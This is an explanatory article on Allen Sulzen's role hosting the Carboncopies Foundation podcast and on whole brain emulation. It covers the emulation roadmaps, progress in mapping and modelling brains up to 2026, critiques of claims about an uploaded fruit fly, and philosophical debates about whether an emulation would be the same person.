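# Allen Sulzen and the Carboncopies Foundation on whole brain emulation: roadmaps, ethics and AI safety

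## Who is Allen Sulzen, and what did he do at the Carboncopies Foundation?

Allen Sulzen hosted the podcast of the Carboncopies Foundation, a California non-profit whose volunteers promote research on whole brain emulation. A whole brain emulation would be a working model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its mental functions on other hardware. Nobody has made one of a human brain. Sulzen hosted the podcast from its first episode, in August 2018, until at least its seventh, in March 2019. Neuroscientists did most of the talking, and his part consisted of introductions, closing remarks and one long interview. His known views on the subject come from those few pages of transcript.

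### What emulating a brain means

The first roadmap to emulation came from a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held in May 2007. The workshop notice, Oxford Martin School's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2007), describes emulation as "one-to-one modelling of the function of the human brain". By this definition, an emulation must do what the brain does, but it need not look like a brain or contain living cells.

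Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who co-founded Carboncopies, explained the idea with a web browser in the podcast's opening episode, Carboncopies' *This Is Mind Uploading and Why Humanity Needs It* (2018). In his comparison, the brain corresponds to the processor, and perception, memory, goals and awareness correspond to the browser. Someone using a browser does not care where each transistor sits on the processor, as long as the processor runs the same code and gives a satisfactory result. If the exact layout mattered, every new processor would break every old program. Programmers can even rewrite the browser from one version to the next, provided that it still displays web pages correctly. Koene takes the word "emulator" from computing, where it means a system that lets one machine run programs written for another.

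The result then depends on the level of detail at which the copy has to be accurate. Koene proposes the level of what he calls the experiential perspective, which covers whatever a person perceives, learns, remembers, wants and is aware of. Nobody notices which synapse (the junction between two neurons) took part in a thought, so an emulation may in principle replace the synapse with anything that does the same job. He grants that the cutoff is far from absolute and depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to cure Alzheimer's disease, for example, has to consider molecules. The comparison with processors and browsers may also make emulation look easier than it is. Engineers designed those as separate layers, with a written specification between them. The brain evolved without such a specification, and only experiments can settle how much of its chemistry an emulation would have to reproduce.

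Koene also relies on what he calls a default hypothesis, that everything about the mind relevant to human experience emerges from processes in the brain. His evidence is that brain damage produces corresponding changes in thought and behaviour. This shows that a mind depends on its brain, but not that a machine with the same functions would have the same mind, which the case for emulation also assumes.

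Two related terms recur in the foundation's material. A substrate-independent mind is one whose functions can run on more than one kind of physical system, not only a biological brain. Mind uploading is the transfer of a person's mind to another substrate, usually through whole brain emulation. Sulzen, like many people, treats "mind uploading" as the everyday name for whole brain emulation, but the two can differ. A laboratory might emulate a mouse's brain to study it, without trying to transfer a mind, and a person might accept that an emulation works but doubt that anyone's mind had been transferred to it.

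Koene links whole brain emulation to present-day medicine through the neural prosthesis, a device that takes over or supports the function of a piece of neural tissue. Engineers record how a circuit responds, build a computational model of it and run the model on a device that communicates with the surrounding tissue. Koene argues that doing this for every piece of the brain would produce a whole brain emulation.

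### The Carboncopies Foundation

Koene dates the founding of Carboncopies to 2010. In Carboncopies' *Mind Uploading in Popular Culture Part I* (2019), he told Sulzen that he came to neuroscience through engineering. He earned a master's degree in electrical engineering, then a doctorate in computational neuroscience at McGill University, and did further work on models of memory at Boston University. He later directed a new department of neural engineering in Spain, where a plan to build probes for the hippocampus and cortex ended when it lost its funding in the financial crisis. He traces part of his interest to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars*, in which computers store cities and people as information and can recreate them.

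Carboncopies' early website said its goal was to reverse engineer neural tissue and whole brains, leading to substrate-independent minds. The organization planned to maintain roadmaps, connect researchers in different fields and find money for new projects. In February 2012 it presented a technology roadmap at the Global Futures congress in Moscow. A donation site lists it under its legal name, *Carboncopies Foundation For Substrate Independent Minds Inc*, which still uses the early term, and says it received non-profit status in 2017.

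The foundation's mission is to "identify, facilitate, and conduct" the research that will produce whole brain emulation. In an older statement of its aims, Carboncopies says it wants emulation as soon as possible, so that generations alive today have a better chance of benefiting. It acknowledges that the technology carries risks and promises that access will be universal and fair, but doesn't explain how a group of volunteers could ensure this. It is more cautious about the science, warning that there is no simple solution and no guarantee that exponential progress in technology "will save the day".

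In his talk in the first episode, Koene gives thriving and survival as the reasons for the mission. On thriving, he argues that biological neurons are too slow for people to notice or respond to microsecond-scale events, as machines can, and that a person who keeps any part of a biological brain keeps some of its limits. On survival, he argues that human abilities fit an evolutionary niche that may disappear, leaving people with a minor role beside other kinds of intelligence unless they can modify their own minds.

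Carboncopies describes itself as "100% volunteer-driven"; if that is true throughout, nobody draws a salary for this work. In July 2026, its *Meet Our Team* page listed Koene as president and chief science officer and Alexander McLin as chair of the board. Other board members included Kenneth Hayworth, who also heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, and Keith Wiley, a computer scientist who has written a book on the metaphysics of uploading. The foundation's home page gives totals of more than 25 workshops and more than 150 volunteers. Its recent activities include a weekly journal club on how brains store memories, a "Brain Emulation Challenge" and a public rebuttal of viral posts about an uploaded fruit fly.

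The series of online workshops began in January 2018. For the first workshop, some participants gathered at 3Scan, a startup that grew out of a machine for slicing and imaging brains, while others spoke or sent in questions over the internet. Most of the podcast's early material came from recordings of that event.

### Sulzen's part in the podcast

| Episode | Published | Subject | What Sulzen does |
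|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2018 | Randal Koene on mind uploading and the reasons to pursue it | States the foundation's aims, introduces Koene, closes |
| 2 | 26 August 2018 | Kenneth Hayworth on preserving brains and mapping them with ion beams | Reads a summary by Keith Wiley, closes |
| 3 | 9 September 2018 | Tony Zador on tracing neurons with DNA barcodes | Introduces the method and the speaker, closes |
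| 4 | 3 October 2018 | Adam Marblestone on optical mapping of brain tissue | Introduces the episode, invites volunteers |
| 5 | 26 October 2018 | Shawn Mikula on slicing and imaging whole mouse brains | Introduces the episode, invites volunteers |
| 6 | 21 January 2019 | Mind uploading in popular culture | Interviews Koene |
| 7 | 6 March 2019 | Panel on the neurotechnology companies Kernel and Neuralink, first part | Announces the next workshop, reads a summary by Wiley |

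In the workshop episodes, Sulzen presented recordings made months earlier at events that Koene ran. In Carboncopies' *Mapping Connectomes with Ion Beam SEM* (2018), Sulzen tells listeners that Koene directed the questions after Hayworth's talk.

Sulzen did not write everything he read out. He credits Wiley with the account of Hayworth's work in episode 2 and the summary of the panel in episode 7. The third episode, Carboncopies' *DNA Barcoding and Projectome Mapping* (2018), opens with an explanation of how Zador labels neurons with random DNA sequences, and Sulzen names no author for it. Nearly the same words appear in the foundation's article on the workshop, Carboncopies' *Transcending Biology*. He may have written the passage or read out someone else's, so it is poor evidence of his technical knowledge. He is more likely to have written the short appeals for volunteers. In Carboncopies'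 *Optical Methods for Molecular Connectomics* (2018) he asks listeners who share "our vision" to volunteer, and he repeats the appeal in Carboncopies' *High-Throughput EM and X-Ray Nano-CT* (2018).

Sulzen describes his position most clearly at the start of episode 7, Carboncopies' *Kernel and Neuralink* (2019), where he says that he hosts the podcast and calls himself "a proud volunteer". He claims no other roles in his introductions. He then announces a workshop on emulation and AI safety for 16 March 2019 and hands over to Koene, who moderates the panel.

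It is unconfirmed whether he also held an office or helped to organize or moderate workshops. The foundation's page for the March 2019 workshop mentions a moderator for calls from the audience but gives no name. The team list of July 2026 does not include Sulzen, but this does not show when he left or whether he did. The list is also weak evidence about his role in 2018 or 2019, because the foundation's positions have changed hands. Sulzen introduced Koene as chairman in the first episode, and McLin now chairs the board. Foresight Institute has published a talk by Anita Fowler as the foundation's president, a title that Koene held in July 2026.

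The podcast continued after the seventh episode. Carboncopies lists another talk by Mikula and an interview with Wiley about his book, without saying who conducted it. In the eleventh episode, *Why WBE From Your Preserved Brain is Probably You*, Wiley discusses personal identity. Carboncopies names no host on its current podcast page.

### What Sulzen said in his own voice

Sulzen gave his fullest statement of the foundation's purpose in a few sentences at the start of episode 1. He said the speakers in the series aim to better understand the human mind and "how we will eventually reach whole brain emulation". He described the foundation as dedicated to research that would preserve, restore and even improve a person's mental experience "beyond the limits of biology". He acknowledged that this was a lot and that the road ahead was long, but said the path was becoming "increasingly clear".

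He says "will eventually" rather than the more cautious "may", but he gives no date and leaves the evidence to his speakers, who only partly support him. In the second episode, Hayworth lays out an ordered series of milestones but also calls the goal "overwhelmingly difficult". Minutes after Sulzen's introduction, Koene warns that a three-dimensional map of the brain's wiring is not a working emulation, and that researchers lack the libraries of neural response functions that would help turn one into the other. In 2018, the path to mapping a brain was becoming clearer, but it was much less clear how to turn that map into a working emulation.

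Preserving, restoring and improving are also rather different aims, and Sulzen moves between them without comment. Restoring a lost function is ordinary medicine, but it can quickly turn into improvement. Koene gives the example of an implant in the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for forming new memories. A patient who received one to repair a failing memory might also be able to choose which new memories to strengthen.

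Sulzen speaks at greater length in episode 6, where he and Koene discuss *Transcendence*, a 2014 film in which colleagues upload a dying scientist, Will Caster, to a computer. Sulzen was "a big fan" of the film. He thought it made Caster seem the same man at the beginning and the end, and he called this a powerful representation of mind uploading. He was praising the portrayal of a character and did not argue in the episode that a real emulation would be the person it copied.

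Sulzen was more forgiving of the film's engineering than Koene, who could not see how anyone would move terabytes of brain data through what looked like an ordinary network cable. Sulzen agreed that the characters would have needed "some really big connections", but supposed that the film-makers chose a cable because viewers have one at home.

Sulzen brought up the technological singularity, the supposed point at which an AI has improved itself so fast that people can no longer follow or predict it. He said it was distinct from whole brain emulation but related to it, and asked Koene to explain the difference to the audience. Koene answered that nobody had shown how an uploaded brain would improve itself in that way, and that the film forced two subjects together. Sulzen said he agreed, but then called the pairing "an interesting choice" and cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book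 he was a fan of, as treating mind uploading as one of several routes to a singularity. Koene replied that the book had glossed over whether an uploaded brain fits the pattern of a runaway AI, and Sulzen answered "Absolutely". He seems to have found the connection more natural than Koene did, though he never argued for it.

His one remark on AI methods came earlier in the same conversation. Koene had said that deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, is just the way the cortex stores patterns. Sulzen asked whether deep learning was then not an AI system but one of many methods the brain uses, and Koene agreed. Neither man gave evidence that the cortex learns as these networks do. Sulzen's question is better read as a check that he had understood his guest than as his own position.

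Sulzen closed by recommending the film as "a good primer on the singularity". He thought it was realistic about some of the potential dangers and benefits, though a little light on the acting. He also liked that it keeps viewers unsure whether the uploaded Caster is good or bad. Almost the first thing Caster does after the upload is ask for an internet connection, and Sulzen recalled that Caster then starts buying stocks.

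## What steps does the roadmap to whole brain emulation contain, and how far have they come?

In the talk that Sulzen introduced, Koene divided the work into four tasks. Researchers must map the structure of a brain, record how its neurons and synapses respond, build a model whose parameters come from those data, and run the model. He took the list from the 2008 Oxford roadmap, and said on the Carboncopies podcast that the greatest difficulty was still getting enough data out of a brain. Seven years later, Carboncopies (2025) wrote in a newsletter that the main difficulty was the third task, building models from the data and checking that they work.

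### From a wiring map to a working model

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Running it as a model requires numbers that the map leaves out. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists these as the strength and delay of each synapse, the current it transfers and the electrical properties of each neuron. Two circuits with the same wiring can behave differently if these numbers differ.

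System identification is a way to find a circuit model's parameters. Experimenters record the signals that enter and leave a circuit, then use statistical regression or machine learning to fit a model that turns inputs into outputs as the circuit does. The wiring map rules out models with connections that do not exist, but several sets of parameters may still fit the same recordings. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, therefore call for experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure the effect on the rest.

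At the foundation's April 2018 workshop, Alicia Smallwood compared this work with reverse engineering a computer chip. *From Brain Preservation to Reconstruction* (Wiley, 2018) describes her example, a project by Ken Shirriff. Shirriff took a chip apart layer by layer, photographed each layer under a microscope, aligned the pictures and identified the components. He then applied standard models of transistor circuits and wrote a software emulation. It showed that the chip was slower with larger numbers because it built up its totals by repeated addition, which an outside observer could only have guessed. The steps resemble those of brain mapping, but engineers already know what a transistor does, whereas neuroscientists have no comparable catalogue of what the many types of neuron and synapse do.

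At the same workshop, Jonathan Gornet of New York University described fitting a model to a real circuit in fruit flies. He matched the shapes of reconstructed neurons with measurements of their activity made before the tissue was sliced. His first model represented each neuron as a tree, with a separate function for the electrical pulse in every branch. To test a circuit that responds to motion, he modelled one neuron's voltage as lights came on from left to right. When he replaced each tree with a single function, the output barely changed and the model ran forty times faster.

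Wiley concluded that synapses and the layout of the whole neuron population matter more than the shape of individual neurons. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one circuit and one kind of stimulus. The method is more useful, because researchers can apply it elsewhere by starting with a detailed model, removing some detail and checking whether the output changes.

### Two routes

In one route, a laboratory preserves a dead brain, slices and images it, traces the neurons and infers from their structure how they worked. The later steps can happen decades after preservation. Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize in 2016 for a preserved rabbit brain and another in March 2018 for a pig's brain. Hayworth argues that the winning method, which combines chemical fixation with cold storage, keeps the synaptic features that hold long-term memories.

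A preserved brain has no activity left to record, so its emulators could check their model only against recordings made during life. Koene raised this problem in April 2018 and asked how detailed such recordings would have to be. The two foundations also offer $100,000 for the first decoding of a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. In November 2025 they gave four smaller awards for progress, but no one had yet won the main prize.

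The other route starts with a living brain and replaces one region at a time. Its leading example is the hippocampal prosthesis that Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California presented in January 2018. Berger's team places electrodes in an input area and an output area of the hippocampus. The device learns how firing patterns in the input area become patterns in the output area, then stimulates the output area to strengthen or take over that step. In April his colleague Dong Song described rats that had learned to press levers and then forgotten the task. When the researchers replayed the recorded firing pattern through electrodes, the rats behaved as if they remembered. Song also reported encouraging early trials with people who had to remember visual patterns.

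Whole brain emulation by this route would need such a device for every region, and the example may not extend easily to others. Koene (2019), in *Where We Go From Here*, calls the results preliminary but promising, and notes that the team chose a part of the hippocampus with a relatively simple structure. The retina is the only other region he names where this kind of modelling had been possible. Most regions still needed better wiring maps first, so the second route depends on some of the same mapping as the first.

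### The mapping methods of January 2018

Four of the January talks dealt mainly with structure. Hayworth builds machines that slice preserved tissue for electron microscopes. These microscopes resolve details a few nanometres across, enough to see synapses, but they cannot image deep tissue, so the operator has to expose it layer by layer. Shawn Mikula wanted to extend the technique from about a cubic millimetre to whole mouse brains, and in weeks instead of years. In his summary for Carboncopies, Wiley reported that Mikula had already sliced and imaged a whole mouse brain. Yet Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, puts the largest imaged rodent sample in 2025 at about one cubic millimetre. Mikula's images were presumably not good enough to trace a complete connectome.

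Tony Zador identifies neurons by injecting random DNA sequences into a group of them. A virus copies each sequence until it fills the cell, including its distant branches. Reading the sequences across the brain shows where each neuron goes, but not which neurons it forms synapses with. Zador had only begun to extend the method to synapses. Adam Marblestone combined DNA barcodes with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its small features. Light microscopes can also show coloured molecular labels, and the barcodes could help correct mistakes where fibres tangle.

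None of these four methods measures a neuron firing. Wiley nevertheless ended his summary by calling emulation "practically destined to come to fruition" if it received enough interest, funding and commitment.

### The Oxford roadmap and its revision

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, had been more guarded. They presented their roadmap "only as a first draft" and called much of it speculative. Their main hypothesis was that emulating a brain does not require understanding the whole of it, only a database of its parts and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment. They thought that extrapolations of existing technology could probably deliver this, and included estimates of the brain's computing demands and projections for processors, memory and disks. They expected an emulation to stay within the range of behaviour that the original might have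 shown under the same noise, rather than match it pulse for pulse, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic.

The 2008 roadmap also included an attempt at a development timeline. Carboncopies' *Oxford Roadmap Review* cites new findings, new technologies and a better grasp of the difficulties as reasons for revisiting the roadmap in 2019. The foundation planned an update with the Future of Humanity Institute and invited some of the 2007 participants to a first online event in June (1 June according to its announcement, 16 June according to Koene). Koene thought the original had concentrated on some problems and neglected others, such as electrical recording from many sites in a living brain.

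After that event, Koene described brain preservation as "scientifically a solved matter" and scanning as increasingly an engineering problem. He considered the path to large-scale recording less clear and saw many open scientific questions in modelling. Carboncopies' *WBE Roadmap part 2* announced a follow-up discussion on 21 September about how to get from a finished scan to an emulation. Koene asked participants to imagine that it was 2030 and they had a complete map of a fruit fly's brain, then consider how they would make it run and how they would know they had succeeded. Such a map became available in 2024, but researchers still have no agreed answer to either question.

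The foundation has not yet published a complete updated roadmap. The Carboncopies update group is releasing it in sections. The Carboncopies site menu lists the sections on fidelity and microscopy as published, one on philosophy and ethics as a preprint, and one on the inverse problem, the inference of a circuit's function from data, as still to come. An earlier project, *SIM/WBE Roadmap Iteration v3*, was expected to finish an update around the end of 2013 but was also delayed. The closest thing to a full technical successor is the 175-page report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which came from outside the foundation. Sandberg, quoted on a project page for the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, called it the most useful quantitative update he had seen.

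### Brains mapped, recorded and modelled by 2025

Most of the figures in this table come from Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report.

| Animal | Neurons | Share recorded together, cell by cell | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About 50% | Complete | Whole nervous system with a virtual body; movements limited and often inaccurate |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | 70–80%, about once a second | Scanned, proofreading under way | Visual and motor responses, also tried in a swimming robot |
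| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | About 1% | Complete for a female and a male | Whole brain with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1–2% | About 1 mm³ | Parts of the cortex in some detail |
| Human | 86 billion | Close to 0% | Small samples | Full number of neurons, with wiring estimated from a brain scan |

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost per neuron at $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. Mouse neurons are larger and more tangled, and Schons puts their cost at more than $1,000 each, which would come to over $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. Much of the expense is human labour. Correcting the software's tracing errors takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron.

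The recording of neural activity has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, by a measure that combines the number of neurons with the sampling speed. Nobody has recorded every pulse from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Schons thinks this may not happen for mice until late this century, if at all. To emulate a mouse before then, researchers would have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem.

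Larger simulations have not removed this obstacle. Dueweke (2025) describes a model of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Jianfeng Feng of Fudan University has simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, using an MRI scan of his own brain to guide the connections. The machine took about ten hours to simulate five minutes, and the simulated brain activity correlated moderately with his real scans. An MRI scan cannot show individual synapses, so the experiment is better evidence of computing capacity than of the ability to copy a particular brain.

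### The simulated fly

The fruit fly provides the best evidence of how much a wiring map can explain without recordings from the same animal. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled more than 127,000 neurons and gave them all the same electrical properties. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts. Incoming pulses push its voltage up or down, depending on the type of transmitter and the number of synapses, and the neuron fires and resets at −45 millivolts. The only free parameter was the size of a single synapse's effect.

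They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. A motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ, fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction, would inhibit feeding, and an experiment on live flies confirmed this. By contrast, John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that most published models had predicted simple functions that researchers already understood.

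Shiu now works at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains. Its home page advertises that the 2024 model matched a real fly's neural responses with 91 percent accuracy. The paper's result is narrower. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions drawn from the feeding and grooming circuits, and 91 percent agreed with experiments. Of these predictions, 106 came from a screen that tested whether activating a type of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis. The model got 101 right, but 92 of the neuron types had no effect, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87 percent. Without the screen, the model's accuracy falls to 84 percent. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, apparently a repost of Eon's launch text, gives 95 percent for motor behaviour, which probably refers to the screen alone.

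In March 2026, Eon connected the brain model to a virtual body and released a video of a fly that walks to food, grooms itself and eats. Eon's chief executive wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) supports a much smaller claim. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly these signals affect actions such as turning. Separate controllers, which the developers had trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The home page's claim of "No machine learning" is therefore wrong for the walking fly.

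The model cannot learn from experience as a real fly does, and it largely lacks hormones and internal states such as hunger. Activity in its visual system has little effect on its behaviour. It also lacks the roughly 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord, which turn the brain's commands into leg movements in a living fly. The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a simple script could have produced much the same video by making the simulated fly groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

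According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton's team, also at the University of Washington, connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the link between them by trial and reward until the fly walked. If a worm's wiring can make a fly body walk, walking is poor evidence that a model of a fly's brain is accurate. Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether its fly did better than one driven by a random network. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

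A newer map fills one of the gaps. *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents the brain and central nervous system of a male fly. The map includes the nerve cord and covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Programmers soon connected it to video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not complete the loop from sensation to movement.

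### Forecasts and the Brain Emulation Challenge

In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, estimated that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly were three to eight years away, and that a human brain emulation was probably a few decades away. The institute was presenting the 2025 report and employs one of its authors, so its estimate is not an independent check on that report. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons also expects a human emulation within a few decades. In 2019, Koene gave a wider range, saying he would be extremely surprised to see one within 20 years and equally surprised if it took more than 100. These forecasts are hard to test while the field has no standard for deciding when an emulation is good enough.

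The optimism of 2018 has held up best for mapping. Only one of the five animals in the table, the worm, had a complete connectome in 2018, and researchers have since finished maps of two adult fruit-fly brains. The speakers' confidence about modelling went well beyond what anyone has yet achieved, and modelling is still the largest gap in the path that Sulzen called increasingly clear. The foundation wrote in December 2025 that no brain, even one with a few hundred neurons, had a validated working model.

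Its main response is the Brain Emulation Challenge, which it was then preparing to launch. Carboncopies explains that neuroscience has no standard reference brains whose circuits researchers fully understand. The foundation's software therefore generates artificial brain tissue with a known circuit and produces the kind of data a laboratory would collect from it. Entrants try to rebuild the circuit from the data, and the organizers can score the result against the original. Carboncopies compares this with ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped advance computer vision, and plans to make the tissue more realistic in each round. The scores should expose methods that fail even under ideal conditions. A method that succeeds could still fail on a real brain, since artificial tissue contains only the mechanisms its designers put in.

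## Would an emulation be the same person, and what would be owed to it?

The organizers of the Brain Emulation Challenge can score a rebuilt circuit because they know the original. If someone rebuilt a whole person, even a perfect score would not settle whether the emulation was the same person. The foundation discussed this question at its workshop of 29 April 2018, which ended with a panel on "Restoring Jane Doe from her Preserved Brain".

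Suppose Jane Doe is dying and asks a hospital to preserve her brain. Doctors pump glutaraldehyde, a chemical fixative, through her blood vessels, as laboratories already do with animals. Hayworth (2018) argues in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* that terminal patients should have this choice. The fixative is deadly, but the plan does not require the tissue to live again. Decades later, a laboratory scans the brain and starts an emulation, which remembers Jane's childhood and answers to her name. The copy problem is whether the emulation is Jane or a new person with her memories.

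In a second version of the case, a gentler method lets the laboratory revive the original Jane as well. Hayworth's procedure does not allow this, but a theory on which the emulation is Jane should also cover cases with two candidates.

### Could one person become two?

Wiley told the workshop that the emulation is probably Jane. He started from the premise that personal identity is mainly psychological, and that a person's psychology is information in the pattern of her neurons. An accurate emulation has the same pattern, so in his view Jane survives whatever happens to the original cells.

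The philosopher Eric Olson describes the psychological view more exactly. A later person continues an earlier one if her mental properties resemble the earlier ones and result from them, in much the way that anyone's mental properties today result from yesterday's. The emulation's memories resemble Jane's and come from her brain, but they arrive through a scanner and a computer program, and it is debatable whether that is close enough to the usual way.

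If the original Jane revives, both candidates meet this definition. Wiley's answer is branching identity, in which Jane's life divides and both candidates continue it. They then have separate experiences and become two different people.

This fits badly with the usual logic of identity. If Jane is both the emulation and the woman in the old body, those two should be one person, yet one may be asleep while the other is at lunch. A defender of branching has to say that each is the same person as the earlier Jane but not the same person as the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit instead gave up the claim of identity. He thought that a person who divides is identical with neither successor but is psychologically continuous with both, and that this continuity is what matters in survival. The two positions have much the same implications for Jane's decision at the hospital.

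Michael Cerullo defends a branching theory, in which consciousness continues wherever psychological structure does, even if that means two streams. He gave a two-part presentation at the foundation's next workshop, on 15 September 2018, and then joined Koene, Wiley and Hayworth for a panel, according to Carboncopies' *Metaphysics and Ethics* (2018).

Many people would still insist that Jane's stream of consciousness stays in the old body and that the emulation starts a new one. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, rejects this even for someone awake throughout the procedure. The feeling of continuity cannot settle the question, because the emulation would have it too. It would remember lying down for the scan and then finding itself somewhere else.

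In *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy*, an opinion piece for the foundation, Michael Ulrich uses a story to test how far people can accept branching. A healthy person is scanned and acquires a robotic twin. The twin travels in space and never ages, while the original grows frail and feels they got the worse deal. Ulrich says that if identity is only information, the original should not care which of them gets what. That seems too strong, since the two have been separate people for years and one can reasonably envy the other. The decision to be scanned raises a harder problem, because on the branching view someone who wants to escape death will both escape it and not escape it.

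Some people avoid the problem by preferring gradual replacement with prostheses, which never produces a second candidate for being the original person. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this preference is mistaken and that either both methods preserve the person or neither does. A reader who is certain that scanning and copying kills Jane could use the same argument to conclude that gradual replacement also kills her, but more slowly.

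### Hayworth's argument from anesthesia

Hayworth based his argument on memory rather than on a general theory of identity. In Wiley's summary, the talk began with physicalism, in effect Koene's default hypothesis that the mind arises from the brain. Hayworth then pointed out that people survive sleep, fainting and anesthesia, which he says they do only because the brain keeps a model of the self and continually writes its story into long-term memory. A patient who wakes from anesthesia still has that story in memory and feels like the same person. If preservation keeps these memories, as Hayworth believes, Jane's emulation would also wake up feeling like the same person.

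To repair some aneurysms, surgeons cool a patient so much that patterned activity between neurons stops for up to an hour, yet nobody thinks the patient is a different person afterward. This is a stronger example than ordinary anesthesia, under which the brain remains active.

This is good evidence that a person can survive a break in brain activity. It is weaker evidence that memory alone makes the surgical patient the same person afterward, because she also wakes with the same brain and body. Severe amnesia is evidence against the memory view, since a woman who has lost decades of memories still seems to be the woman her family knew. Hayworth can partly answer this objection because he counts learned and innate memory as well as memories of events.

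If there are two candidates, his argument supports both equally. He also holds that if the mind is computational, there is "no further fact" about identity. Once Jane's relatives know how each candidate came about and what each remembers, they have nothing left to discover about which one is really Jane.

### If a person is a living body

The main rival view is that Jane is her body, or the living organism. On that view she died in the hospital, and the emulation is someone new who wrongly believes that she is Jane. If the original revives, she is Jane, and having Jane's memories gives the emulation no claim to be her. Most people would probably say this about the second version, and it avoids the logical problem.

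Brain transplants are a harder case for the bodily view. If surgeons moved Jane's living brain into another body, most people would expect Jane to go with it. A defender can reply that identity follows the brain and not the whole body, but must then explain why the brain matters so much if not for the psychology it supports. Ulrich mentions another possible condition, continuity in space, which the emulation also fails to meet. He finds no decisive argument for this condition, but he does not want to dismiss the wish for it as mere prejudice.

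### How much error is tolerable?

Koene approached the question as an engineer and proposed a "neural fingerprint", some objective measurement of the brain's structure or activity that identifies one individual. If Jane's emulation had the same fingerprint as Jane, the laboratory could judge it to be the same person. He would also compare the emulation's results on behavioural tests with Jane's results from before preservation. She would have to plan for this while she was alive.

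No model is exact, so the laboratory would also have to decide how far two fingerprints may differ. Koene left this open in 2018. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, explain why the choice is difficult. If the tracing software misses some synapses, the emulation may lose memories. If the simulation's time steps are too long, its neurons can fire together artificially, but halving the step typically doubles the computation. Small errors of different kinds may combine, and nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

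They therefore propose a large set of tests. Some would compare neurons' firing rates, the intervals between pulses and the correlations between cells. Others would test skills and memory. In one, a subject watches a series of letters and responds when the current letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Personal questions would check for memories that only Jane should have. The emulation should match Jane's results rather than score highly, so if she was dyslexic, it should be too. Even a successful upload might change her personality and goals, so they suggest testing soon after the procedure.

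Linssen and Koene call such tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity, and they set no pass mark. The tests also don't resolve the copy problem. Two emulations made from one scan would have the same fingerprint and pass the same tests, so a match can show that an emulation resembles Jane without establishing that it is her.

The Jane Doe panel, led by Diana Deca and Stephen Larson, suggested that people stop treating survival as simple success or failure and accept "a partial chance of identity preservation". That could mean that Jane has a 70 percent chance of surviving completely, or that she is certain to survive with 70 percent of her memories and character. The first reading is a gamble about an unknown fact, while the second makes survival a matter of degree. The second fits Hayworth's view, since memories can be lost a few at a time, but it fits the bodily view less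 well, because an emulation has none of Jane's body.

### Would the emulation feel anything?

All of this assumes that an emulation would be conscious. Carboncopies' *Consciousness* (2019) announced a 14 December 2019 event about how to define and measure consciousness and how an emulated brain could generate it. The event consisted of recorded interviews followed by a live panel. Carboncopies' *What is Personal Identity and how can it Survive Mind Uploading* (2020) describes a March 2020 event about how anyone could confirm a person's identity from the outside and from the inside.

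Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, describes a serious objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. Neurons constantly convert signals between electrical and chemical form. If consciousness depends on that exchange and on the particular biological hardware that performs it, a model that reproduces only the firing of neurons could lack consciousness. An emulation would then need to include detail below the level of the neuron, and a digital one might never be conscious. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* draws a related distinction. A simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, whereas a duplicate has the same relevant physical properties and causal processes. Just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet, a simulated brain might produce no experience.

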